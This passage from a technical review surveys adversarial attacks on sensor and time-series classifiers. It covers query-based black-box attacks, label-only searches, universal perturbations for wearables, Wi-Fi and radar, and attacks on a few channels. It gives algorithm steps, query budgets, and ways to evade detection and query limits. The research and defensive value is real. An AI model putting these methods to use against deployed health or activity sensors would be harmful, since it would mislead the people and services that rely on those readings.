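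ZOO-L0 reduces the number of changed values. It starts with a successful perturbation from Ada-ZOO, sets the smallest change to zero and adjusts the others to restore the chosen label. If the changes are 0.30, −0.15 and 0.02, it removes the 0.02 first. It repeats these steps until the attack fails or the perturbation's L2 norm exceeds 1.1 times its original value. Each removal requires more queries.

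ZOO-MWU concentrates on influential values. MWU stands for multiplicative weights update, a method for learning which of several options to rely on. The weight of value i is

pᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(α·vᵢ))

where vᵢ is Adam's running average of the squared slopes at that value and α is −0.1. A value with no history has a weight of 0.5, and one with vᵢ = 10 has a weight of 0.73. The published pseudocode always picks the value with the highest weight, so it could keep returning to the first value with a non-zero slope. Shen and colleagues also describe random sampling based on the weights, which would avoid this.

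When attacking many windows, ZOO-MWU also favours the positions that earlier successful perturbations changed most. This should help if the network relies heavily on one channel. It may help less in choosing time steps, because each window of walking can start at a different point in the stride.

The table shows the average results.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries, compared with ZOO | L0 size, compared with ZOO | L2 size, compared with AutoZOOM |
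|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 50% | – | – | smallest of all |
| AutoZOOM | 60% | slightly fewer | larger | – |
| Ada-ZOO | 72% | 25% fewer | 29% smaller | 80% smaller |
| ZOO-L0 | 71% | 15% fewer | 38% smaller | 80% smaller |
| ZOO-MWU | 74% | 11% fewer | 33% smaller | 81% smaller |
| All three combined | 76% | 29% fewer | 64% smaller | 84% smaller |

Shen and colleagues report success rates up to 51% higher, with 25% fewer queries and 84% less perturbation, but these three figures do not all come from the same comparison. The 51% is a relative gain over ZOO, from 50% to 76%, or 26 percentage points. The 84% is relative to AutoZOOM, which made by far the largest changes to the signal. Plain ZOO's perturbations had the smallest L2 norm of all, so the combined attack achieved its higher success rate partly by changing the signal more.

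The 74% figure for ZOO-MWU may also be slightly high, because its reported gains over ZOO and AutoZOOM both imply about 72%. The query averages exclude failed attacks, which can each use the full budget of 2,000 queries.

AutoZOOM's advantage over ZOO almost disappeared on these signals. The reported percentages imply that it saved less than 10% of the queries, compared with at least 93% on images. One likely reason is that the largest images had 268,203 values, which made estimating slopes one value at a time far more wasteful than it is for a window with hundreds or thousands of values. The 2,000-query budget also hides some of the difference, because attacks that would have needed more queries count as failures and are left out of the average.

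### Why recurrent networks are harder to attack

On UWave, the arm-gesture dataset, AutoZOOM made a convolutional network assign the attacker's chosen label to 100% of windows. The success rate was 67% on an attention model, which compares each time step with the others, and 18% on a recurrent network. Ding and colleagues attribute the lower rates to poor gradient estimates. They argue that recurrent and attention models multiply variables together, and that probing all values at once works badly on such functions.

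Their example is f = x₁·x₂. At the point (1, 3), the true gradient is (3, 1). A probe along (1, −1) raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same small amount. f then rises at a rate of 2, so the estimated gradient is 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2), which has the wrong sign for x₂. Probing each variable separately gives the correct gradient.

The linear function 3x₁ + x₂ also has the gradient (3, 1), and the same probe gives the same wrong estimate, (2, −2), so the product does not cause the error. A probe along (1, 1) gives (4, 4) for both functions, and the average of the two estimates is the correct gradient, (3, 1). The error is therefore noise, which more queries can remove.

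Removing the noise from SPSA's slope estimates takes many queries when the input is large, because the estimate at each reading also includes the slopes at all the other readings, with random signs. Ding and colleagues averaged 100 probes per estimate, which leaves noise about three times as large as a typical slope for the 945 values of a UWave gesture. The attack can still make progress because the useful part of the estimates adds up over many steps while the noise partly cancels out.

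Ding and colleagues measured how accurately each method found the 50 positions with the steepest slopes. The table compares that accuracy with the success rates of SPSA and white-box PGD, which uses exact gradients.

| Target model | Accuracy, one value at a time | Accuracy, all at once (SPSA) | SPSA success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 92.2% | 75.4% | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| Attention | 96.4% | 75.3% | 51.1% | 58.0% |
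| Recurrent | 96.1% | 76.4% | 14.8% | 22.7% |

SPSA found the steepest positions about equally well on all three networks, so poor estimates alone cannot explain why its success rate ranged from 14.8% to 98.9%. PGD, which has no estimation error, also did much worse on the recurrent network. More likely, this recurrent network is harder to push to a chosen label when no reading may change by more than 0.3. PGD's lower score on the convolutional network suggests that the attack was not well tuned.

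Ding and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem that limits how far the final loss can exceed its starting value. The limit grows with the number of values and the largest gradient. But under the conditions they consider typical, the limit is positive, so the theorem does not guarantee progress on any type of network.

### Searching for influential time steps

Estimating one slope at a time removes the noise, but it takes 946 queries on a UWave gesture, even with a single probe per value plus one query for the unaltered window. Ding and colleagues' attack, BlackTreeS, avoids most of this cost by first looking for the time steps that matter. It scores a whole stretch of the window with one query:

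s = |f(X + η·e) − f(X)| ÷ η

Here e is 1 at every reading in the stretch and 0 elsewhere, so the probe raises those readings by η. The attack divides the window into four stretches and scores each one. It keeps the highest-scoring stretches, divides each into four, and repeats until each stretch is a single time step.

Suppose an attacker wants to find the most influential of a window's 16 time steps. Scoring four stretches of four steps each, and then each step in the best stretch, takes eight queries instead of 16, not counting the one for the unaltered window. BlackTreeS keeps up to 20 stretches at each level of its search. On a UWave gesture, a search of this kind should take roughly 200 queries, plus 60 to estimate the slopes of three channels at the 20 chosen time steps.

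The search can miss influential readings whose effects cancel out. If raising one reading increases the loss and raising its neighbour lowers it by the same amount, a stretch containing both readings gets a score of zero. On UWave, the search was 81% to 88% accurate at finding the steepest positions, compared with 92% to 96% for separate probes.

After each search, the attack alters the chosen readings and checks the label. If it has not succeeded, it searches again and adds more positions, up to a maximum of 100. Changing few readings is meant to keep the window close to the thin region of natural signals and so avoid detection.

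BlackTreeS had a success rate of 27.3% against an LSTM, a common recurrent network, compared with 19.3% for the best earlier black-box attacks. Its detection rate was 6.8%, compared with 90.9% for AutoZOOM. The test set had only 88 windows, so the gain in success is seven windows (24 compared with 17).

Attack success and detection together provide stronger evidence than the detection rate alone, which also covers failed attempts. Of AutoZOOM's 88 windows, 80 were detected, so at most eight could have fooled the LSTM without raising an alarm. Only six of BlackTreeS's windows were detected, so at least 18 of its 24 successes escaped detection. BlackTreeS stops early if it finds no influential positions, so some of its failed attempts may have been hard to detect because the windows had hardly changed.

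Choosing the right time steps helps the attack. When Ding and colleagues chose time steps at random instead of by tree search, the average success rate across five classifiers on UWave fell from 57.5% to 27.5%, and the detection rate rose from 14.3% to 49.8%. The success rate also fell by 20 percentage points on a climate dataset and by 11.5 on a dataset of eye data.

Researchers still use BlackTreeS as a baseline. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports that it succeeded 74.0% of the time on one dataset and 51.8% on another, compared with 84.6% and 50.2% for PGD. Random perturbations succeeded less than 3% of the time on both.

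### Searching with labels alone

Small probes rarely change a label, so the boundary attack, which Brendel and colleagues developed for images, starts with an input that already has the label the attacker wants. To disguise a window of walking as sitting, the attacker begins with a real recording of sitting and gradually makes it more like the walking window.

Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020) applied the method to heart recordings in *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*. In each round, the attacker takes a random step that keeps the signal at the same distance from the original recording, then a short step towards the original. If the model still returns the chosen label, the attacker keeps the new signal. Otherwise the attacker goes back and tries another direction. Lam and colleagues also smoothed the random steps, because unsmoothed ones left the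 signal jagged.

Progress is slow because each step is small. If every accepted round brings the signal 1% closer, halving the distance takes 69 accepted rounds, and many rounds fail. Lam and colleagues needed an average of 31,564 queries per recording.

HopSkipJump, a later version, uses its queries more systematically. As Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022) describe in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, the attacker blends the original signal with the current adversarial example and uses binary search to find the mixture at which the label changes. Ten queries locate this point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two signals.

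At that point, even tiny changes can alter the label. The attacker sends a batch of randomly altered copies, initially 100 in this study, and compares the changes that produced the desired label with those that did not to estimate which direction leads away from the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that direction, then uses binary search again to find a boundary point closer to the original.

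Raising the query limit from 2,500 to 15,000 reduced the median L2 distance between the altered heart recordings and their originals from 42.8 to 19.7. The attacker starts with an adversarial example, so a tight limit results in a larger change rather than a failed attack.

The gap between score access and label-only access is just as clear on images, where *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. One of these score-based attacks, Square, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It is unclear how well Square would work on sensor windows, where neighbouring rows of data may come from unrelated sensors.

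*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) argues that researchers have given too little attention to where label-only attacks begin their search. It also shows that methods that flip the signs of a perturbation in effect estimate the signs of the gradient.

### Starting from a substitute

An attacker can start from a perturbation made on a substitute model. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) did this in a label-only attack on an image classifier, and the average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries.

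Singh and Sikdar, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack for Deep Learning Classifiers in IoT Applications*, used even fewer queries on household electricity data. Their target models detect whether a given appliance is running. The attacker follows the gradient of a substitute model, sends the target at most four queries per input, and uses them only to check whether the target's label has changed. These checks raised the success rate from 35.9% to 71.3% for kettles and from 30.0% to 56.4% for vacuum cleaners.

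The checks help because the attacker can use them to decide when to stop. The attack without checks ended as soon as it fooled the substitute, so it could stop just short of the target model's boundary, while the attack with checks continued until it fooled the target model or reached the limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger perturbations, which an attacker could also try without querying the target model.

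### What query limits change

A service can limit how many queries each user sends. The table shows how long different numbers of queries would take on a device that classifies one window every 1.28 seconds, and under a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a day.

| Use | Queries | One every 1.28 seconds | 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success checks for a substitute attack | 4 | 5 seconds | under a day |
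| One full gradient of a 384-value window | 768 | 16 minutes | under a day |
| The budget in Shen and colleagues' tests | 2,000 | 43 minutes | 2 days |
| HopSkipJump at its highest limit | 15,000 | 5.3 hours | 15 days |
| Boundary attack, average | 31,564 | 11.2 hours | 32 days |
| 50 BIM steps with estimated gradients | 38,400 | 13.7 hours | 38 days |

The label-only figures come from heart recordings, and Lam and colleagues' had 9,000 values each, so a shorter activity window might need fewer queries.

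The attacker uses all of these queries to alter a single window, so these attacks suit stored recordings, not live signals. The attacker must also be able to set the exact values in each submitted window.

Limits also change which kind of attack needs fewer queries. At 500 queries per window, an attacker who alters ten windows uses 5,000 queries, enough to train a substitute in the earlier example. An attacker who has trained a substitute can alter more windows without further queries, although many of the resulting examples may not transfer.

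Nemoto and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries per patient, but warn that attackers could use several accounts. Limits set by a cloud service would not help if the classifier runs on a device that the attacker can buy and feed with chosen windows.

A service can also hide its scores and show only the final prediction. Label-only attacks still work, because they need only that prediction, but they take more queries, and only a limit on queries can then stop the search. Tamura and colleagues nevertheless left query attacks out of their handwriting study, saying that deployed services usually show only the final prediction and that this prevents repeated probing.

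A service could also look for suspicious patterns in the queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that label-only attacks may send tens of thousands of very similar queries, which a service can recognise if it stores past ones. This is harder with wearables, because a person who sits still for an hour also produces thousands of nearly identical windows.

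## One perturbation for every input

The query attacks described so far can spend thousands of queries on a single window, and the attacker needs a recording of that window first. A universal perturbation avoids both costs. The attacker computes one fixed pattern v in advance and adds it to every window. The pattern is universal if it satisfies

P(F(X + v) ≠ F(X)) ≥ 1 − η, with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

where X is a window drawn at random from the data the classifier receives. The share of windows that change label is called the fooling rate, and η is the share of failures the attacker will accept. If η is 0.2, the pattern must change the label of at least 80% of windows. Belkhouja calls η the fooling rate itself, which does not fit the formula.

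The definition of a universal perturbation does not limit what the attacker knows about the model. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* calls universal perturbations "a stronger black-box setting", but an attacker can also compute one with full access to the target's gradients. The attacker does not need to see the signal to which the perturbation will be added.

Using one perturbation for every input suits live sensing, where an input-specific attack such as FGSM would be computed too late to alter the readings. For a WISDM window, the perturbation consists of 3 × 200 = 600 stored numbers, and a compromised sensor can apply it with one addition per reading.

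### Comparison with random noise

Adding the same random noise to every input is a far weaker attack than adding a universal perturbation. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) compared the two on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A universal perturbation with about 4% of the L2 norm of an average image changed the label of 85% of images, while random vectors of the same norm changed 10%. For most images, random noise would have to be about ten times larger to have the same effect.

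"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" attributes the success of a single perturbation to the shape of the classifier's decision boundaries. The shortest route across the boundary points in similar directions for many images, so one perturbation can push many of them across. Adding a random vector from a 100-dimensional space that captured these shared directions fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of new images.

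Most of the perturbed images ended up in a few "dominant" classes. This matters more for activity recognition, which has fewer classes. If a pattern makes the classifier label every window as sitting, it still labels the real sitting windows correctly. With six equally common activities, such a pattern can therefore fool the classifier on at most 83% of windows (five in six), compared with 99.9% for 1,000 equally common classes.

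A perturbation that makes the classifier label every activity as sitting is also easy for the wearer to notice. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, list this as a weakness of universal attacks in general and suggest perturbations that affect only some classes as a stealthier alternative.

### How to compute the pattern

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs a set of sample inputs and a model whose gradients the attacker can compute. For sensor windows, it works as follows:

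1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the first window and classify it with v added. If its label has changed, go on to the next window.
3. If the label has not changed, find the smallest correction Δv that changes it. The original algorithm uses DeepFool for this.
4. Add Δv to v. If v now exceeds the size limit, move it back to the nearest permitted pattern.
5. After going through all the windows, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

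Suppose no value of v may exceed 0.1 in size. If two values of v are 0.08 and −0.05, and the corrections for the next window are 0.04 and 0.01, the sums are 0.12 and −0.04. The algorithm cuts the first sum back to 0.1 and keeps the second. Under an L2 limit, it would instead scale down all of v.

A correction that causes one window to be misclassified may undo the misclassification of another, so the algorithm usually needs several passes. It may never reach the target if the size limit is too tight. It also does not look for the smallest universal perturbation, and the result depends on the order of the inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried five different orders and got five perturbations that were almost at right angles to one another.

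The attacker does not need much data. A perturbation computed on 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, fooled the classifier on more than 30% of new photographs.

The original algorithm is slow because it corrects v for one input at a time. Newer methods treat v like the weights of a network and update it with gradients from a batch of inputs. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, one of these methods fooled a standard image network 97.4% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the original.

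### Results on single-channel series

In *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series* (2021), Rathore, Basak and colleagues adapted the algorithm to 54 single-channel datasets from the UCR archive. They had full access to the target networks and allowed no value to change by more than 0.1. Their version replaces DeepFool with a search along the gradient. It skips series that the network already mislabels and those on which FGSM cannot fool the network, and it stops after at most ten passes.

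Accuracy fell on 45 of the 54 datasets, and by more than ten percentage points on 40 of them. The table shows the network's accuracy on the gesture datasets, which contain accelerometer readings. The Cricket data records umpires' hand signals.

| Dataset | No attack | Universal | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWave, x axis | 78.0% | 16.1% | 26.2% | 0.9% |
| UWave, y axis | 66.7% | 31.8% | 20.1% | 0.2% |
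| UWave, z axis | 75.0% | 33.4% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
| UWave, all axes in one series | 86.2% | 35.6% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Cricket, x axis | 79.0% | 75.1% | 26.2% | 10.5% |
| Cricket, y axis | 80.5% | 52.6% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| Cricket, z axis | 81.5% | 63.8% | 17.9% | 5.9% |

On UWave, one universal pattern did about as much damage as FGSM, and more on the x axis, probably because FGSM relies on a single large step. BIM was much stronger than both. On Cricket, the universal pattern was far weaker than either input-specific attack, so a universal attack that works on one set of arm movements may not work on another.

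The pattern had little or no effect on several simulated datasets, where FGSM also did poorly. On Fish, a dataset of outlines converted into series, less than 10% of the training data was enough for a success rate of 70%. That rate includes series the network mislabelled even without the attack, but on Fish these were only 2.3%.

### Black-box use on a substitute

An attacker without the target's gradients can run the algorithm on a substitute model and hope the perturbation transfers to the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred fairly well between six image networks. Each perturbation fooled the network it was computed on 78% to 94% of the time, and the others 39% to 74%.

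As part of MTS-AdLens, Belkhouja and Doppa tested a single perturbation for every input on the WISDM dataset. They ran DeepFool repeatedly until the perturbation reached a chosen fooling rate on the substitute model. The table shows the share of windows each model mislabelled.

| Error rate on the substitute | Error rate on the target | Share of the effect that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 83% |
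| 0.85 | 0.62 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |

Lowering the fooling rate on the substitute from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced the rate on the target by more, 30 percentage points. An attacker should therefore aim for a high rate on the substitute even if a lower one would be enough. A pattern that fools the substitute on almost every window probably pushes many windows well past the substitute's decision boundary, so they can still fool the target when its boundary is somewhat different.

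The error rate of 0.9 is possible even with six activities because walking and jogging dominate WISDM, while the other four activities average only 7.5% of the readings each. A pattern that made the classifier label every window as one of the rarer activities could cause errors on more than 92% of windows.

Belkhouja and Doppa don't report the size of these patterns or compare them with random noise, so part of the effect could come from heavy distortion. Their later TSA-STAT attack also has a universal version, which uses a polynomial instead of an added pattern. Other researchers have computed universal perturbations for brain recordings.

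### Universal attacks on radio sensing

The strongest physical evidence comes from Wi-Fi. Li and colleagues used a universal perturbation to fool activity recognition 90.47% of the time. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing* describes how the attacker slightly alters the pilot symbols, known signals that a transmitter includes in each packet. The attacker trains the perturbation with a method based on the CW attack so that it works across different radio conditions and noise levels. The experimenters transmitted the altered packets and tested two sensing systems with 35 participants over three months.

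*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* reports lower rates on recorded data. Its perturbations had a tenth of the signal's power, or about 32% of its amplitude. With no other constraint, they fooled activity recognition 59.1% of the time on one dataset and 72.3% on another. When the perturbations also had to preserve the patterns found in real Wi-Fi signals, the rates fell to 30.3% and 20.5%.

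The results behind these averages varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 11 to 27 percentage points. The task mattered even more. Averaged over the limited and unlimited versions, universal perturbations fooled person-identification models only 0.4% of the time on the first dataset and 5.5% on the second.

Researchers have also reported a targeted, universal black-box attack on activity recognition by millimetre-wave radar, which senses movement from reflected short-wavelength radio signals. The attack's average success rate was over 90%. This figure reflects how the classifiers respond to altered data, and an attacker would still need a way to produce the alteration in the radar's surroundings. Most research on attacks against wireless activity recognition has not addressed that problem. One group attacked such a radar system physically, using metal reflectors, but their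 attack relied on a backdoor.

### The unknown start of the window

Belkhouja and Doppa, like Rathore and colleagues, added their patterns to data already divided into windows, so the first value of the pattern always lined up with the first reading in the window. An attacker on a live stream does not know where the software will start each window, so they cannot rely on this alignment.

Suppose a compromised sensor repeats a pattern of 128 steps without a break, and the classifier also uses windows of 128 steps. A window can start at any of 128 points in the pattern. The classifier therefore receives

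X + roll(v, k), with k between 0 and 127

where roll shifts the pattern by k steps and moves the values that drop off one end to the other. If every offset is equally likely, the real fooling rate is the average over all 128. A pattern that worked at only one of them would be in the right place less than 1% of the time.

Small shifts in time weaken a pattern's fast oscillations more than its slow ones. A pattern has to line up with the gradient to raise the loss, as in FGSM. At a sampling rate of 50 Hz, a 10 Hz component repeats every five steps, so a shift of one step is a fifth of a cycle, or 72°, and leaves cos 72° ≈ 31% of its effect. A 2 Hz component repeats every 25 steps. It keeps 97% of its effect after a shift of one step but loses almost all of it after six, and after 12 it lowers the loss.

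If neighbouring windows overlap by half, they start 64 steps apart and contain the pattern at two different offsets, k and k + 64. The attacker can remove this difference by repeating a pattern of only 64 steps. Every window then contains the same arrangement, and there are 64 possible offsets instead of 128. However, this leaves the attacker only 192 values to choose across three channels, instead of 384.

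The shortest possible pattern is one time step long. It adds a constant offset to each channel, so timing no longer matters. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) includes a video version, which repeats the same perturbation on all 16 frames of a clip. On a three-channel accelerometer, however, the attacker can choose only three numbers, one offset per channel.

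### Training a pattern to work at every offset

The alternative is to keep the long pattern and compute it to work wherever the window starts. The same 2018 paper trains a network to produce a perturbation for a whole clip, shifting the perturbation by every possible offset during training. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) instead draws a random shift for each video at every training step. Its universal perturbation, a flicker added to the whole scene, fooled the network 83% of the time when the starting frame was arbitrary.

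*Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) shows how to build the shifts into an algorithm like the one above. A slight timing error was enough to neutralise its ordinary attack. The improved version shifts the pattern before adding it to a training signal, computes the gradient at that position, and shifts the gradient back before updating the stored pattern. The updates therefore account for many offsets, and the attacker broadcasts the pattern in a continuous loop.

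An attacker can also perturb only a short part of the input. *Just One Moment* (2020) perturbs a single video frame and reports that action-recognition networks remained highly vulnerable to a universal version of this attack, even when the offset was unknown.

These results concern video and radar, but the method isn't specific to either, and an attacker could apply it to accelerometer windows. The pattern would probably lose more strength against some classifiers than others. The network used by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues averages its filter responses over time, so a pattern's position in the window should matter relatively little. The WISDM network in MTS-AdLens feeds its filter responses into a fully connected layer, which can give each position a different weight. Its error rate of 0.75 is therefore a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve without knowing where the window starts.

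### Overlapping windows and normalisation

Because overlapping windows share readings, an attacker who wants a run of wrong labels must find changes that work in several windows at once.

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested a single perturbation across overlapping windows at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Their CNN reads two channels that measure particles lost from a beam while a crystal rotates, and detects when the crystal is correctly aligned. The window advances one reading at a time. They computed the perturbation to change the labels of windows 190 to 205 of one scan, so that overlapping windows shared the same altered readings. The labels changed from correct alignment to a weaker effect that operators do not want, and the class probabilities moved smoothly from one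 window to the next.

This shows that one set of changes can keep fooling a classifier as the window moves. It does not show that a universal pattern can do the same, because Fink and colleagues used the network's gradients to fit the perturbation to one known scan. The perturbation also stayed attached to the same readings as the window moved, whereas a repeating universal pattern can shift relative to both the window and the recorded movement. Fink and colleagues suggest that a perturbation keeps working as the window moves unless it exploits something in the network that depends on exact position.

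An attacker who can respond to the signal faces a similar restriction. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) considers an attacker who can change each input only once, as it arrives. Its attack on spoken keywords perturbs only the newest input, if this causes an error while keeping the average perturbation within the size limit. In the paper, models with shorter windows are more robust, which makes sense because each altered input then affects fewer predictions.

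The CERN classifier also normalises each window separately. For each channel, it subtracts the window's mean from every reading and divides by the standard deviation. This removes any constant offset, which rules out the one-step pattern described above. The strength of other patterns depends on the window's standard deviation. If readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 g during sitting and 0.5 g during jogging, a pattern of 0.01 g becomes about 0.2 during sitting and 0.02 during jogging.

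Ignoring such processing can make an attack look much stronger than it is. When Fink and colleagues attacked the normalised input directly in one test, only 9.5% of windows appeared robust. When they passed the altered signals through the real processing and enforced the intended limits, 76.7% were robust. These attacks were input-specific, but a universal pattern computed on normalised windows would have the same problem once a sensor had to add it to raw readings.

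### Predicting a perturbation from past readings

A third option, between a fixed pattern and a perturbation fitted to the whole window, is to base the perturbation on recent readings. These help predict the next ones, since a person who is walking will probably take another step. GRAW uses this approach on Wi-Fi signals. *Privacy on the Fly*, from November 2025, applies it to phone motion sensors to stop apps from inferring the user's gender or age. The phone adds the perturbation before any app can read the data.

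The tool, PATN, is a recurrent network. Its encoder compresses the last 30 steps of sensor data, each covering half a second, into a summary. Its decoder uses the summary to produce perturbations for the next 10 steps, one after another. This takes 0.36 milliseconds, so the perturbation is ready before the readings it will change.

PATN also has to handle unknown window positions, because an app can start its analysis at any time. During training, it joins the previous perturbation to the current one, slides a window across both, and trains on the average of the two highest losses, which come from the positions where the perturbation works worst. This step raised the success rate on misaligned windows from 30.56% to 39.43%, close to the 40.11% reached on aligned windows without it. This is the most direct evidence that timing matters for motion data and that training can remove most of the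 drop from misalignment.

The table compares PATN with other methods under the same limit on perturbation size. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct prediction.

| Method | Information about the current signal | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 14.37% | 4.12% |
| Universal perturbation | none | 9.61% | 3.17% |
| FGSM or PGD, computed on past readings | past readings | 23.95% | 12.99% |
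| PATN | past readings | 40.11% | 44.95% |

The universal perturbation did worse than random noise, the opposite of the result on images. This may be partly because there are only two labels. A pattern that pushes windows towards "male" can make the classifier mislabel women's data, but it reinforces the correct label for men's. PATN can use past readings to predict the classifier's likely label and push towards the other one.

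The size limit was also very tight. No reading could change by more than 5% of the channel's standard deviation, whereas Rathore and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1 on series that are generally scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The printed formula also limits the change to 5% of the channel's mean, which would allow almost no change on a gyroscope axis whose readings average close to zero. Even under such tight limits, a universal perturbation that performs worse than random noise was probably not well fitted, so the table is weak evidence against universal attacks in general. FGSM and PGD also have identical scores on every measure, which would be unusual if the tests had run them as two different attacks.

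A success rate of 40% is substantial, because random guessing between two labels would change only half of a classifier's correct predictions. The perturbations had little effect on ordinary uses of the data. For example, a step counter registered 7,937 steps instead of 7,916.

PATN's training uses the gradients of the classifiers it is meant to fool, so the main results are white-box. On the gender task, it succeeded 29% to 37% of the time against three types of network not used in training. An attacker could use the same method to make a wearable report the wrong activity, but would have to both read and change the sensor's output.

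## Attacks through a few sensors

Most of the attacks described so far alter every channel of a window. Someone who takes over one device out of several can change only that device's readings, which are the accessible channels. In PAMAP2, each of the three motion units supplies 12 of the 36 channels. If B is a mask containing 1 for every accessible channel and 0 for the others, the classifier receives

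X′ = X + B ∘ δ

where ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, so δ has no effect on channels the attacker cannot reach.

The FGSM calculation gives a rough estimate of how much this weakens an attack. An FGSM step raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient sizes |gᵢ| at the values the attacker changes. If the gradients are equally large everywhere, an attacker with a third of the channels gets a third of the sum and must triple ε to raise the loss by the same amount. The L2 size of the perturbation then grows by a factor of only √3 ≈ 1.7, because the larger changes affect fewer values. The required ε also depends on which channels the attacker can reach. If the accessible third accounts for 60% of the sum, raising ε by two-thirds is enough.

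### The critical-channel search

MTS-AdLens includes a search for critical channels, the ones whose removal lowers the classifier's accuracy most. Belkhouja and Doppa rank the channels as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the validation windows with all channels intact.
2. Set one channel to zero in every validation window, measure the accuracy again, and restore the channel. Do this for each channel in turn. The fall in accuracy is the channel's score.
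3. Put the channel with the highest score next in the ranking and leave it at zero from then on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every channel has a rank.

The attacker then alters as many channels from the top of the ranking as they can reach.

Suppose a classifier uses four channels. A and B come from two accelerometers in the same device and are nearly identical, G comes from a gyroscope, and M comes from a magnetometer. With all four channels, the classifier is 90% accurate. The table gives invented numbers for its accuracy in each round of the search.

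| Already at zero | A also zero | B also zero | G also zero | M also zero | Next in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88% | 87% | 80% | 85% | G |
| G | 76% | 75% | – | 70% | M |
| G, M | 66% | 64% | – | – | B |
| G, M, B | 25% | – | – | – | A |

The accelerometer channels, A and B, rank last because the classifier can lose either one and still rely on the other. Suppose that setting both to zero, with G and M intact, would cut accuracy by 45 points, to 45%. An attacker who can alter two channels and follows the ranking will choose G and M, whose removal lowers accuracy by only 20 points. The search misses the stronger pair because it never removes both A and B while keeping G and M. The only sign of the pair's importance is the drop from 64% to 25% in the last round.

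Such duplicates probably exist in real data, since the two accelerometers in each PAMAP2 unit record the same movement. Testing every combination would find them, but there are about 1.25 billion ways to choose 12 channels out of 36. Treating similar channels as a group would require fewer tests.

Redundancy can also hide the value of a single channel. Suppose the classifier labels a window "running" if the average of A and B exceeds 0.4, and both channels read 1. Setting A to 0 lowers the average to 0.5 and leaves the label unchanged, but setting A to −1 lowers the average to 0 and changes the label. Removing a channel shows how well the classifier performs without it, but an attacker needs to know how much a false reading can change its output. An attacker with a substitute model could measure this more directly by adding up the gradient sizes for each channel, which takes one backward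 pass per window.

Zero is not a neutral value either. Because an accelerometer also measures gravity, zero on all three axes would mean the device was in free fall. On rescaled data, zero may represent a different reading. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from giving the network an input unlike anything in its training data.

### How many queries the ranking takes

Ranking n channels takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 accuracy tests, not counting the one with all channels intact. That is 666 tests for the 36 channels of PAMAP2 and 5,778 for the 107 channels of Opportunity. An attacker who can alter only a fifth of the channels can stop after 231 tests on PAMAP2 or 2,037 on Opportunity.

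Each test classifies the whole validation set. With 1,000 validation windows, a full ranking takes 666,000 classifications for PAMAP2 and about 5.8 million for Opportunity. An attacker who runs them on a substitute model needs no queries to the target. On a device that classifies one window every 1.28 seconds, the ranking takes about 10 days for PAMAP2 and about 86 days for Opportunity.

Belkhouja's description is inconsistent about which model the attacker tests. In the pseudocode, the attacker measures accuracy on the substitute, but in the accompanying text, the attacker runs the tests on the target model. The pseudocode is probably right, because the same text later calls the result the ranking of the substitute's channels. The validation labels still come from the target, but the attacker has already queried it for them when training the substitute.

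Ranking the channels on the substitute saves queries but may produce the wrong order. Belkhouja and Doppa found that two CNNs with different architectures can rank the same channels differently, and their ranking-based defence exploits this difference. An attacker could rank the channels on the substitute and use queries only to compare a few promising sets of channels. Comparing five sets on 100 windows each would take 500 queries.

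The attacker must also be able to reach the highest-ranked channels. Taking over a device gives access to all its channels and no others, but the search ranks channels individually, so the best seven may be spread over three devices. The data also may not show which device produced which channel, so an attacker might learn that channel 17 is critical without knowing which sensor to take over. Ranking whole devices would be more useful, and with three devices it would take only six tests.

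### Results with limited channels

Belkhouja and Doppa tested attacks with limited access on Opportunity, PAMAP2 and two other datasets. In one, called DLA, 24 ultrasound sensors track a robot in a room. The other contains readings from environmental sensors in a smart home. They attacked CNNs with three convolutional layers.

FGSM raised the target model's error rate by up to 20 percentage points with access to 30% of the channels, which is about 11 channels in PAMAP2 (roughly one motion unit) and 32 in Opportunity. PGD performed about as well as FGSM on these two datasets but much better on the smart-home data, where it lowered accuracy by 80% with less than 40% of the channels.

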